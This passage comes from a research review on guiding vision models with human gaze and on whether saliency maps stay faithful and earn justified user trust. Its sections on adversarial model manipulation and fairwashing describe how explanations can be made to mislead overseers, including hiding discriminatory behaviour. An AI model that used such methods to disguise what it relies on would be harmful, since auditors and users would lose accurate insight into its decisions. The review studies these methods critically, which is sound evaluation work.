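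Sarch and colleagues checked whether the points in the model's reasoning lay on or near the things it described, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. After reinforcement learning, 84.1% of points did so with GGR and 79.8% without gaze. The written reasoning therefore describes the picture more reliably with GGR, but it could still differ from the process that produced the answer. For example, a model can point correctly at a person in a yellow shirt while its answer can still depend on something else.

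Ying and colleagues examined how plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy are related in 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, a dataset whose marked regions are exact object outlines, not gaze. They sorted the explanations by faithfulness, using tests that keep or remove the regions each explanation ranks highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when the map matched the marked regions best, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them worst. Among the least faithful, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that a human-looking map is a useful sign of a correct answer only if the map is also faithful.

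## Experiments with planted shortcuts

With ordinary photographs, researchers can only infer what a network relies on, using imperfect tests. Planting a shortcut removes part of this uncertainty. Researchers add a cue to the training images, such as a square whose colour depends on the label, so they know where the cue is and that it is irrelevant to the task. They can then change or remove the cue to measure how much the network's accuracy depends on it, without using a saliency map. This lets them check whether training on human attention data changes what the network uses or only its saliency maps.

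### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures in ten classes, at random positions on photographs from CIFAR-10, and trained networks to name the clothing. They planted three kinds of shortcut, each in a separate version of the dataset. The patch shortcut is a coloured square in the upper-left corner, like the markers that sometimes appear at the edge of medical images. The background shortcut pairs each kind of clothing with one kind of photograph. The colour shortcut tints the whole image.

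The cue matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on new images with the same match rate and on images with random cues. At a 95% match rate, a network that used only the cue would score about 95% on the matched test and 10% on the random one. Ordinary training did make the networks rely on the cue. As the match rate rose, accuracy went up on the matched test and down on the random one, most steeply for the patch and the tint.

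The experiments used a ResNet18 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The transformer started out more accurate and had less room to improve, but its results led to the same general conclusions. The details below are for ResNet18.

### The four VisFIS objectives

The human data in this experiment are exact outlines of the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four ways of using them, all from VisFIS, the method that Ying and colleagues developed for question answering. Two of them change the training images:

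- **Sufficiency** shows the network a copy of the image in which the average background colour replaces everything except the clothing, and trains it to give the correct label.
- **Uncertainty** covers the clothing with a disc and trains the network to give all ten classes the same probability. A disc is better than a cut-out here, because the shape of the hole would reveal the garment.

The other two act on the saliency map, for which Dembinsky and colleagues used the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each pixel. They ignored the gradient's sign and scaled the map S to add up to 1. With an outline H that is 1 on the clothing and 0 elsewhere, the penalties are:

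invariance = Σ S · (1 − H)

alignment = 1 − Σ S · H / √( Σ S² · Σ H² )

**Invariance** is the share of saliency that falls outside the clothing. **Alignment** also requires the map to cover the clothing evenly, as an invented image of four cells shows:

| Patch | Collar | Sleeve | Background | Invariance penalty | Alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
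| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that recognises a shirt by its collar alone satisfies invariance, but alignment penalises it slightly more than a network whose map puts 40% of its saliency on the patch. Alignment therefore discourages a faithful saliency map when a network reasonably relies on only part of the object.

Dembinsky and colleagues added each objective to the usual classification loss with a weight λ. They also combined all four objectives, using the weights they had chosen for each one separately.

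### Accuracy and maps improved under different objectives

Sufficiency raised accuracy on images with random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It helped most with the patch and with strongly matched backgrounds, because blanking out the surroundings removes both cues, and less with the tint, which also colours the clothing. Invariance and alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, and uncertainty rarely helped. These figures may be slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues report the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the random-cue test. Choosing the best of five values on the same images used for the score can produce a small gain by chance.

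Accuracy on the matched test often fell when accuracy on the random test rose. This drop is not a failure, because a network that stops using a cue loses the accuracy it gained from that cue.

To measure reliance more directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks images that contained only the clothing or only the cue, and subtracted cue-only accuracy from clothing-only accuracy. A network that scores 60% on clothing alone and 90% on patches alone gets −30 points. After ordinary training, the networks relied more on the patch than on the clothing at all three match rates. The sufficiency objective shifted reliance towards the clothing more consistently than any other single one, again mostly for the patch and the strongly matched backgrounds.

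The saliency maps showed a different pattern. Dembinsky and colleagues computed maps with six methods and measured the share of saliency on the clothing. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. The gains were clearest for three gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one). They were weaker and less consistent for Occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and observe the network's response. This would be expected if part of the improvement came from changes in the gradient, which the training targeted, rather than in the network's behaviour.

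Ying and colleagues had found a different ranking. In their question-answering experiment with exact object outlines, alignment alone raised accuracy on questions with changed answers by 4.8 points, sufficiency by 4.1, invariance by 2.1 and uncertainty by 1.5. Training on maps can therefore improve accuracy more than it did with the clothing images. It may have worked better in this experiment because the network received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, or because the misleading cue was the wording of the question.

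### A map that moved further than the model

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing pixels with the average colour, once from most to least salient and once from least to most salient. After each step i they recorded whether the network still gave its original answer (1) or not (0). With Mᵢ for the most-salient-first order and Lᵢ for the reverse, the score over n steps is:

score = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

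A faithful map scores high because the answer changes early in one order and late in the other. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

No objective reliably raised the faithfulness score. The invariance and alignment objectives improved it in some settings, mainly for the gradient methods. The sufficiency objective often lowered it. With backgrounds matched at 95%, sufficiency made the network more accurate on random cues and more reliant on the clothing, but the score fell for all six explanation methods.

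The most informative case is the patch matched at 95%, with all four objectives combined. Accuracy rose on random cues and on clothing alone, and fell on patches alone, while the maps moved substantially towards the clothing. By these measures the training had worked, but faithfulness fell across the explanation methods. Before training, the maps had correctly pointed to the patch the network was using. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training appears to have moved the maps further towards the clothing than it moved the network's behaviour.

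Suppose 90% of a network's answer depends on the patch, and its saliency map assigns the patch 90% of the saliency. Suppose training then cuts the true share to 50% and the map's share to 10%. The network has improved, but a user who trusts the map would now underestimate the network's dependence on the patch by 40 percentage points.

The score may also have dropped because clothing is larger than a patch and has redundant parts. When a map ranks a patch first, the answer can change in a single step. If the answer changes after three steps of 20 instead of one, the score falls from about 5.5 to 3.7, even when both maps are ranked perfectly. The fall for Occlusion, LIME and SHAP is consistent with this explanation, because the training did not target those maps. The result is good evidence that the faithfulness score can fall while behaviour improves, but weaker evidence of how misleading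 the new maps were. Replacing only the patch in each image and comparing the change in the output with the patch's share of saliency would help to separate the two explanations.

A saliency map can show where a cue is without showing what it is. For example, a network that uses only the tint can detect it in the pixels of a shirt. A map that highlights the shirt is then correct about the location but does not identify the tint as the cue. Human attention maps have the same limit, because they show that people looked at the shirt but not whether its shape or its colour should count.

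### Penalising a cue whose location is known

Training on maps can remove a shortcut almost completely in simpler conditions. For Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, the images were handwritten digits or clothing with a small grey square in one corner, whose shade depended on the label in training and was random in the test. One method, called RRR (right for the right reasons), penalised gradients on the square. Their version of HINT instead rewarded saliency on the object. These are the accuracies on test images:

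| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Without the planted cue | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Gradients on the square penalised (RRR) | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Saliency on the object rewarded (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% |

RRR recovered all the lost accuracy, far more than the map objectives of Dembinsky and colleagues did. But it used a mask of the shortcut, which can only be made if someone already knows what the shortcut is. Gaze data are more like HINT's input, since they show what people attended to but not which other regions could mislead the model. On the clothing data, HINT's reward did not improve accuracy.

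On the digits, RRR reduced the share of the square that the gradient map highlighted from 23.1% to zero, but LIME still highlighted 32.1% of the square and Grad-CAM 13.3%. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the network still relied on the square to some extent. Yet the network was as accurate as one trained without the cue, so it is unlikely to have relied on the square much. More likely, some of the remaining highlights are errors of LIME and Grad-CAM. Such errors would be hard to establish without a planted cue.

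### X-rays from different hospitals and angles

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks with better-placed saliency maps also perform better when conditions change. They began with artificial images containing one or two crosses and a box whose corner indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. An ordinary network got every test comparison wrong. Methods that trained the network to use only the crosses improved both its accuracy and its maps, with one exception. A network trained on images with everything around the crosses scrambled, so that it never saw an intact box, answered well, but its maps still highlighted the box.

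A more realistic test used real X-rays, with shortcuts created by the choice of patients. In a heart dataset, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the test images had the reverse proportions. A pneumonia dataset was skewed in the same way by the direction from which the X-rays were taken.

They compared several methods. GradMask penalises gradients outside a marked region, as invariance does. ActDiff processes each image with and without scrambled surroundings and penalises differences in the network's internal representation, so it acts on how the network responds to the image. In the table, accuracy is the probability that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one (0.5 is chance), and overlap compares the brightest part of the gradient map with the marked region (1 is perfect):

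| Training | Heart: accuracy | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: accuracy | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled surroundings only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff improved accuracy the most but made the saliency maps slightly worse, while GradMask produced the best maps but only chance accuracy. The heart data showed no such trade-off, but the most accurate method again did not improve the maps. Viviano and colleagues now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose whether a network has learned a shortcut.

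That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The marked region in the heart images was only a circle that excluded the edges, so a high overlap means little. Differences between hospitals and viewing angles also affect how the lungs look, so a network can use them without relying on anything outside the marked region. As Viviano and colleagues acknowledge, their methods can't remove a misleading cue inside that region. Methods that use gaze data would have the same limitation.

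When the viewing angle was unrelated to pneumonia, ActDiff lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.60, while GradMask left it almost unchanged. Forcing a network to ignore the surroundings can therefore reduce accuracy when there is no shortcut to remove.

### Changing the maps on purpose

Saliency maps can also change a lot while the network's answers barely change. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers with the same kind of loss as explanation-guided training, but with meaningless targets. One target was a frame around the edge of the picture, used for every image. After retraining, a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps matched the frame closely enough to count as fooled for 97.3% of 10,000 new images, while the network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

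They also tested whether changing the network's saliency maps had changed which image regions it relied on. They had trained a DenseNet121 so that its Grad-CAM maps were dark where they had originally been brightest. When they disturbed image regions in the order given by the original maps, the altered network's confidence fell almost exactly as the original network's had. Following the order given by the new maps reduced its confidence less than a random order did. The altered network therefore still used much the same regions, although its new maps highlighted others.

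*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this result by proving that for any classifier there is another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different maps. For example, suppose that a pixel x₂ is black, with the value 0, in every image, and that the score is x₁ + c · x₂. The constant c never affects the score, but it is the gradient for x₂, so a large c makes the map brightest at a pixel that contributes nothing to the score of any real image.

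Training a network to match human gaze does not necessarily make its saliency maps misleading. A frame around the edge of an image contains little useful information, so a network can match it and stay accurate only if its maps stop reflecting how it makes predictions. Human attention maps usually cover useful evidence, so a network can match them by using that evidence. Heo and colleagues show that a good match and stable accuracy are not enough to tell whether a network uses the evidence its maps highlight.

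A second explanation method can sometimes reveal the difference. The ResNet-50 with frame-shaped Grad-CAM maps fooled layer-wise relevance propagation on only 0.8% of images. But this check is unreliable, because retraining to fool layer-wise relevance propagation also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1%. Methods that hide parts of the input, such as LIME and SHAP, are vulnerable too. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), developers can build discriminatory models for which these methods produce explanations that appear fair.

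### Recorded gaze and a planted cue

None of these experiments used eye tracking. Human attention maps are less exact than outlines, so gaze would work less well for excluding a patch, especially one close to the object.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) combined recorded gaze with a planted cue. They trained networks to imitate people playing 15 Atari games, and in one version of each game the screen also displayed the player's previous action. Because players often repeat an action, a network can copy the display instead of learning to play. The gaze objective pulled the activations of the last convolutional layer towards where the player had looked.

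Gaze training improved on ordinary imitation by an average of 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% in the games with the display. The larger gain suggests that gaze helped against the shortcut in particular, but it only partly solved the problem. Based on the reported scores, the display lowered scores per game by an average of about 30% for ordinary networks and about 22% for gaze-trained networks. In DemonAttack, the losses were 64% and 61%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues present clearer activation maps for a driving task as evidence of better explanations, but they did not test whether the maps were faithful, and they had no shuffled control.

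Other claims that gaze reduces shortcuts have weaker evidence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image*, used radiologists' gaze to train a chest X-ray classifier, and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.2% on one dataset and from 75.7% to 85.1% on another. Their only evidence about shortcuts is this accuracy and some Grad-CAM images. They planted no cue and did not change the conditions between training and test, so a shortcut that worked in training would probably also have worked in the test.

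HAG-XAI fits saliency maps to human gaze without changing the model, which could hide a shortcut that the unadjusted maps would have shown. Liu and colleagues did not test for this. *Hide and Seek* (2026) provides a suitable design. It trains models on data with a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the images and measures each model's reliance on the shortcut as the difference in accuracy with and without it. An explanation method passes if its results follow that difference. TCAV, an established method that scores the influence of named concepts, showed no significant relation to it on either of two datasets.

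For HAG-XAI, the test would compare the share of saliency on the cue before and after fitting to human attention data. A marker in the corner of a street scene would probably remain visible in the saliency map, because HAG-XAI starts from the network's own activations and gradients. A shadow under a car would be harder to distinguish, because the blur that makes the map resemble human attention could merge the shadow with the car.

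## What users say about their trust

In the 2024 journal version of HAG-XAI, Liu and colleagues report that the method increased users' trust for both image classifiers and object detectors, but their abstract does not give the size of the increase. Their 2023 preprint had no trust study. In it, they only cited earlier work, including the HINT paper, as a sign that human-like explanations could make users trust a system.

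Trust rose in both cases, but faithfulness rose for the detectors and fell for the classifiers, so better faithfulness can't explain both increases. In both cases, the maps became more similar to human attention maps, and probably smoother. Users can't see whether a map is faithful, so they were probably responding to how the maps looked.

### Why a higher rating is ambiguous

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines overtrust as relying on a system when it is wrong, and disuse as failing to rely on it when it is right. A saliency map that increases trust may reduce disuse but also increase overtrust, and an average trust rating doesn't show which effect is larger.

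Whether more trust is an improvement also depends on how much users trusted the model to begin with. ResNet-50 labelled about 91% of the HAG-XAI photographs correctly, so a rise in trust would make users' view of the model more accurate if they had expected it to be right 60% of the time, but less accurate if they had already expected 95%.

The evidence that good explanations increase trust is mixed, according to Visser and colleagues, although many researchers assume that they do. One possible reason is that explanations can reveal faults, which should lower trust. The survey also draws on psychological research that treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, though few studies have tested this idea. For example, a driver may rely on a car's detector and still watch the road for its mistakes. If a more human-like saliency map made the driver less watchful, a questionnaire that measured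 only trust could miss the change.

Most of this research uses a definition of trust that requires some risk to the person who trusts. People who rate heatmaps in an experiment usually lose nothing if the network is wrong, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what they would do in a car or a hospital.

### Explanations designed to win trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, designed explanations to make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicts which defendants will flee or commit another crime, to help judges decide whom to release on bail. The data covered about 32,000 defendants and 37 features, such as age, marital status and criminal record.

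Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include past time in jail and past failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two features the students wanted, and was 83% accurate.

The model was a list of if-then rules, so people could read exactly how it worked. The three explanations were also lists of rules, and each reproduced nearly all of the model's outputs. Of the original students, 41 saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

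| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and the students' written reasons confirm this. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be chance. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so it is weak evidence that showing the desired features helped.

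An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them, because features are often related. If two features always have the same value, an explanation that uses one will agree in every case with a model that uses the other. In real data, a defendant's postcode can partly stand in for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani call agreement between outputs fidelity, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

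This is strong evidence that explanations can produce unwarranted trust, but it applies to HAG-XAI only by analogy. Lakkaraju and Bastani's algorithm excluded unwanted features from its explanations, which HAG-XAI has no way to do. But their algorithm also favored explanations that included what people wanted to see, and fitting HAG-XAI to human attention is similar.

A small follow-up suggests that letting users explore several explanations of the same model could be a remedy. Six other students could do this, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

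### Changing only where the highlights fall

If HAG-XAI's maps raise trust because they resemble human attention, changing only the position of the highlights should have the same effect. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues came close to testing this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), using a simulated system that distinguished cats from dogs.

Sixty students each reviewed 40 pictures with the system's answers. The researchers fixed the system's accuracy at either 70% or 95%. One group saw no explanations, a second saw red boxes on telling features such as eyes, ears and paws, and a third saw boxes on the background or on vague patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers' ratings confirmed which boxes were meaningful.

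Afterwards, the students looked at 50 new pictures without answers or boxes and predicted whether the system would classify each one correctly. They also estimated its overall accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen the meaningless boxes predicted significantly fewer correct answers than either other group. The type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in these predictions. It accounted for 13% of the variation in the accuracy estimates, where only the difference between the groups with meaningless boxes and no boxes was significant.

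Meaningful boxes did not raise perceived accuracy above the level with no explanation. If the same holds for saliency maps, a more human-looking map may mainly prevent the loss of confidence that an odd map causes. This affects how to interpret HAG-XAI's trust result, because a method can raise trust compared with patchy maps without raising it compared with no map.

Nourani and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a mistake, since all groups at a given accuracy level saw the same proportion of correct answers. But the students were predicting results on new pictures, and a system that recognises cats by the trees behind them may well fail when the background changes, so it was reasonable to expect more errors.

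No study discussed here varied only the human-likeness of a real network's saliency maps. Nourani and colleagues came closest, keeping the images, answers and accuracy the same across groups. But they used boxes that were not based on human attention data or a real model, and measured perceived accuracy instead of asking about trust.

A suitable experiment for HAG-XAI would compare its maps with equally smooth maps from the same network, made with either no gaze data or shuffled gaze data. It would also include a damaged network, to check whether the adjusted maps also raise trust in that network.

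### Three kinds of map, the same trust

Saliency maps can look very different without affecting trust. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods for explaining the same ResNet-50. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured areas, guided backpropagation mostly traces edges, and LIME cuts out whole sections of the image.

The analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw only one kind of map. For each of 12 classes of object, they looked at three pictures with their maps and estimated how often the network classified that type of object correctly. They then judged whether it would classify six further pictures correctly. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5:

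| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Trust in the saliency maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
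| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of saliency inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

None of the differences in trust or satisfaction was statistically significant. The margins of error allow a difference of up to about 0.4 points in trust in the classifier, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups but did not report more trust. Guided backpropagation, however, scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including the deletion test.

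Kares and colleagues also checked whether users estimated accuracy better when the mathematical scores were better. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, users made smaller errors on classes where more of the saliency fell inside the object's box. But for LIME, users made larger errors on classes with higher insertion scores. Because each score varied over only 12 classes, a few unusual classes could have produced either pattern.

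Kares and colleagues' trust result differs from those of earlier studies in which people preferred Grad-CAM to LIME or trusted it more. Those studies mostly relied on a single question, such as asking people to rank the maps, while Kares and colleagues asked three questions about trust in the classifier and three about trust in the maps. Ranking also encourages people to compare how the maps look, which someone who sees only one kind of map can't do. The size of any trust gain from HAG-XAI could therefore depend on whether the same people saw both the adjusted and unadjusted maps.

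The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether saliency maps increase trust at all. Kares and colleagues cite a review in which only about half of the studies comparing explanations with none, or with random ones, found a positive effect.

Experts can also report more trust without learning whether a map is faithful. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reviewed Grad-CAM maps for a system that identifies blood cells and reported increased trust in 86.7% of their evaluations. The regions they identified closely matched the highlighted regions in 74.7% of cases. According to the paper, this agreement is evidence of plausibility but can't show how the network reached its predictions. The 86.7% figure alone also doesn't show whether trust rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

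### Information that a saliency map leaves out

Users may trust a system more when its explanations contain information that saliency maps lack. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested this with a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia appears as cloudy areas in the lungs. A saliency map can mark where the network found evidence, but it doesn't show what a healthy lung would look like there.

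Their method instead produces a counterfactual image, a slightly altered X-ray that the network classifies differently. Two image generators learn to turn healthy X-rays into ones with pneumonia and back. Training penalises changes that the generators can't reverse. It also takes account of the network's decisions, because otherwise the altered image could be realistic but show differences that the network never uses.

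In a study with people who were not medical experts, counterfactual images led to significantly more trust and satisfaction than saliency maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants also understood the system better, which makes the extra trust easier to defend than if only their trust ratings had risen. The gain came from a different type of explanation rather than from moving the highlights to where people look.

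Surgeons also wanted information that saliency maps don't provide. For Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, 47 neurosurgeons assessed explanations for a system that outlines anatomy during operations on the pituitary gland. They all saw the same still image with five different explanations, and rated each on five questions from 1 to 5:

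| Explanation | Average rating | Shows how accurate the prediction is | Useful for the surgeon's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the system's certainty | 4.18 | 4.32 | 3.96 |
| Certainty as a percentage | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Similarity to the training images, as a percentage | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.70 |
| Similar training images | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.38 |

The saliency map had the lowest average rating, though its scores did not differ significantly from those of the two similarity-based explanations. In a separate ranking, the surgeons placed the saliency map second last, ahead of the similar training images. They did not rank it significantly higher than the outlines without any explanation.

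One surgeon objected that the saliency map showed where the system was looking but not "whether it's confident about its predictions". Another complained that it emphasised obvious boundaries more than the areas between structures, where mistakes are most dangerous. Fitting the map to surgeons' gaze might help with the second complaint, but it would not show how confident the system is.

These ratings concern the idea of a saliency map more than any particular method's output. Khan and colleagues drew the overlays by hand with made-up values, so the complaint about boundaries applies to their drawing. They measured satisfaction and preferences but did not test whether the explanations changed surgeons' trust.

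### Trust after the system makes mistakes

A trust rating at the end of an experiment can miss how trust changes when a system starts to fail. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied this change in a simulated baggage check with 280 participants. An AI system screened X-ray images of bags for threats, and the participants decided whether to clear each bag or send it for a second inspection. The system first made a series of correct decisions to build trust, then several mistakes in a row.

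The researchers varied whether the explanation was a saliency map or a set of similar examples, and whether the mistakes were false alarms or missed threats, which can have much worse consequences at an airport. They also varied whether explanations appeared for every bag, only for difficult bags, or only when participants asked for them.

In the study by Wang and colleagues, the type of explanation affected how much people followed the system while it was making mistakes. The type of mistake affected whether people checked the system's decisions during the mistakes and how much they followed it afterwards. Stated trust depended on when the explanations appeared, so a trust rating could change with when an interface shows its maps, even if the maps stay the same. The study did not vary how human-like the saliency maps were.

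In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues distinguished trust from behaviour in a study of hiring decisions. They asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants, using CVs and scores from an AI system. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores, but these were not saliency maps.

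Participants reported more trust in the system when its scores were accurate, so their stated trust was partly warranted. How strongly the scores violated participants' expectations statistically accounted for all of this difference in trust. Explanations made little difference to how closely people followed accurate scores, but led them to stay closer to inaccurate ones. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to make mistakes more noticeable. A human-looking saliency map could also increase the influence of a wrong answer if it made that answer seem less surprising.

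## Whether users understand the model or decide better

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. They can test how well people use it by checking whether they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Neither test requires asking people how much they trust the model.

### Predicting what a detector will find

*Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 68 young adults could predict the output of Yolo-v5s, one of the detectors used with HAG-XAI. The pictures came from CODA, a collection of unusual driving scenes. In each set of 32 pictures, about half of the relevant objects were hits (objects the detector correctly found), and the rest were split about equally between misses and false alarms (objects it wrongly reported).

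In one task, boxes marked the real targets in a scene. Participants clicked on the targets they expected the detector to find, and on anything else they expected it to wrongly report as a target. In another task, they saw a target that the detector had found, then the same picture with a block of random colours covering a twentieth of the target's box. They judged whether the detector's output would change.

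Participants did both tasks twice, on different pictures. In between came a training phase in which coloured boxes marked the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. One group could also switch to a FullGrad-CAM++ map of each picture, while the other saw only the boxes. The table gives the p-values, where anything below 0.05 counts as significant:

| What participants had to predict | Better after training? | Effect of training | Extra effect of the maps |
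|---|---|---|---|
| Which false alarms the detector would raise | Yes | below 0.001 | 0.845 |
| Which targets it would find and which it would miss | No | 0.244 | 0.533 |
| Whether covering part of a target would change the output | Yes | 0.009 | 0.713 |
| Share of targets it would find in each scene | No | 0.439 | 0.798 |
| Share of its detections that would be right | No | 0.375 | 0.158 |

Seeing the detector's outputs improved some predictions. Adding the maps brought no further gain, though the study could have missed a modest benefit. For the covered targets, the F value (which compares an effect with random variation) was 7.17 for training and 0.14 for the extra effect of the maps. If the groups were equal in size, an F value of 0.14 means their improvements differed by about 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error of almost half a standard deviation.

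The improvement on false alarms may also be smaller than it looks. Qi and colleagues measured the share of the detector's false alarms that participants clicked on, with no deduction for wrong clicks. Participants marked more objects as false alarms after training, which would raise this share even if they clicked at random. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because every participant went through the training.

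At first, participants assumed that the detector would perform much as they did. Training weakened this assumption, but their estimates of the detector's performance did not become more accurate. Qi and colleagues call this an illusory sense of understanding. Participants whose eye movements became more varied after training improved more on false alarms, but their estimates of how often the detector's reports were right became less accurate.

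### Why the maps added nothing

Qi and colleagues think people already look at the features a detector uses, so they can work out its behaviour from its outputs. To check this, they turned participants' eye movements during the prediction tasks into human attention maps and ran a deletion test on them. These maps were about as faithful as the FullGrad-CAM++ maps (p = 0.960 in the first task and 0.942 in the second). The two kinds of map also tended to score high on the same pictures (correlations of 0.79 and 0.53).

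This evidence is weaker than it seems. Boxes marked the targets in both tasks, so participants had little reason to look elsewhere, and their gaze would have matched any detector that relies on the targets. The correlations may also come from differences between the pictures. Removing a few pixels can hide a distant car but not a nearby lorry, so two maps may both score well on the car and badly on the lorry even if they highlight different parts of each vehicle.

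The experiment used FullGrad-CAM++ maps, not HAG-XAI maps, so it doesn't settle whether maps fitted to gaze would help. FullGrad-CAM++ maps for Yolo-v5s are patchy and scored far below HAG-XAI on the insertion test, and their poor quality may be why participants learned little from them. But if Qi and colleagues' explanation is right, maps that look more like gaze should teach users even less, since they highlight what users would have assumed anyway.

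Users have more to learn about image classifiers. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants predicted which of two labels a network had given to each of 89 images, 41 without saliency maps and 46 with them. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, people typically expected the network to answer as they would, and the maps helped them correct this belief. A saliency map is useful here when it differs from what the viewer expected, so fitting it to gaze data could make it less useful by reducing that difference.

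### Picture fragments that people can read

*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) compared maps made by people with maps made by explanation methods. It tested how well people and a network could recognise a scene from the most important 5% of the picture, with the rest blacked out. The 60 photographs showed lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields.

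Two kinds of fragment came from 25 people. An eye tracker recorded their gaze while they deliberately looked at the relevant areas, and they also outlined the area they considered most relevant. The other two kinds came from explanations of a ResNet-152 network, one produced by Grad-CAM and one by XRAI, which divides a picture into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients.

In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people read a word, saw a fragment and decided whether the two matched. When the word was wrong, it named the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. In a further experiment, 32 people rated from 1 to 10 how well each fragment showed its class. The ResNet-152 then classified the same fragments:

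| Source of the fragment | People's errors | People's rating | Network's confidence in the right class | Right class among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 7.7% | 7.9 | 1.8% | 13% |
| Drawing | 7.8% | 7.8 | 8.4% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0% | 7.0 | 2.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 14.4% | 6.3 | 5.7% | 17% |

People identified the class equally well from gaze fragments and drawings, but the network did far better with drawings. The gap was widest for lighthouses and windmills, where the network's top five predictions included the right class for 80% of the drawings and 35% of the gaze fragments. People made errors on about 4% of both. According to the paper, this may be because the gaze fragments were scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people could easily ignore but the network could not.

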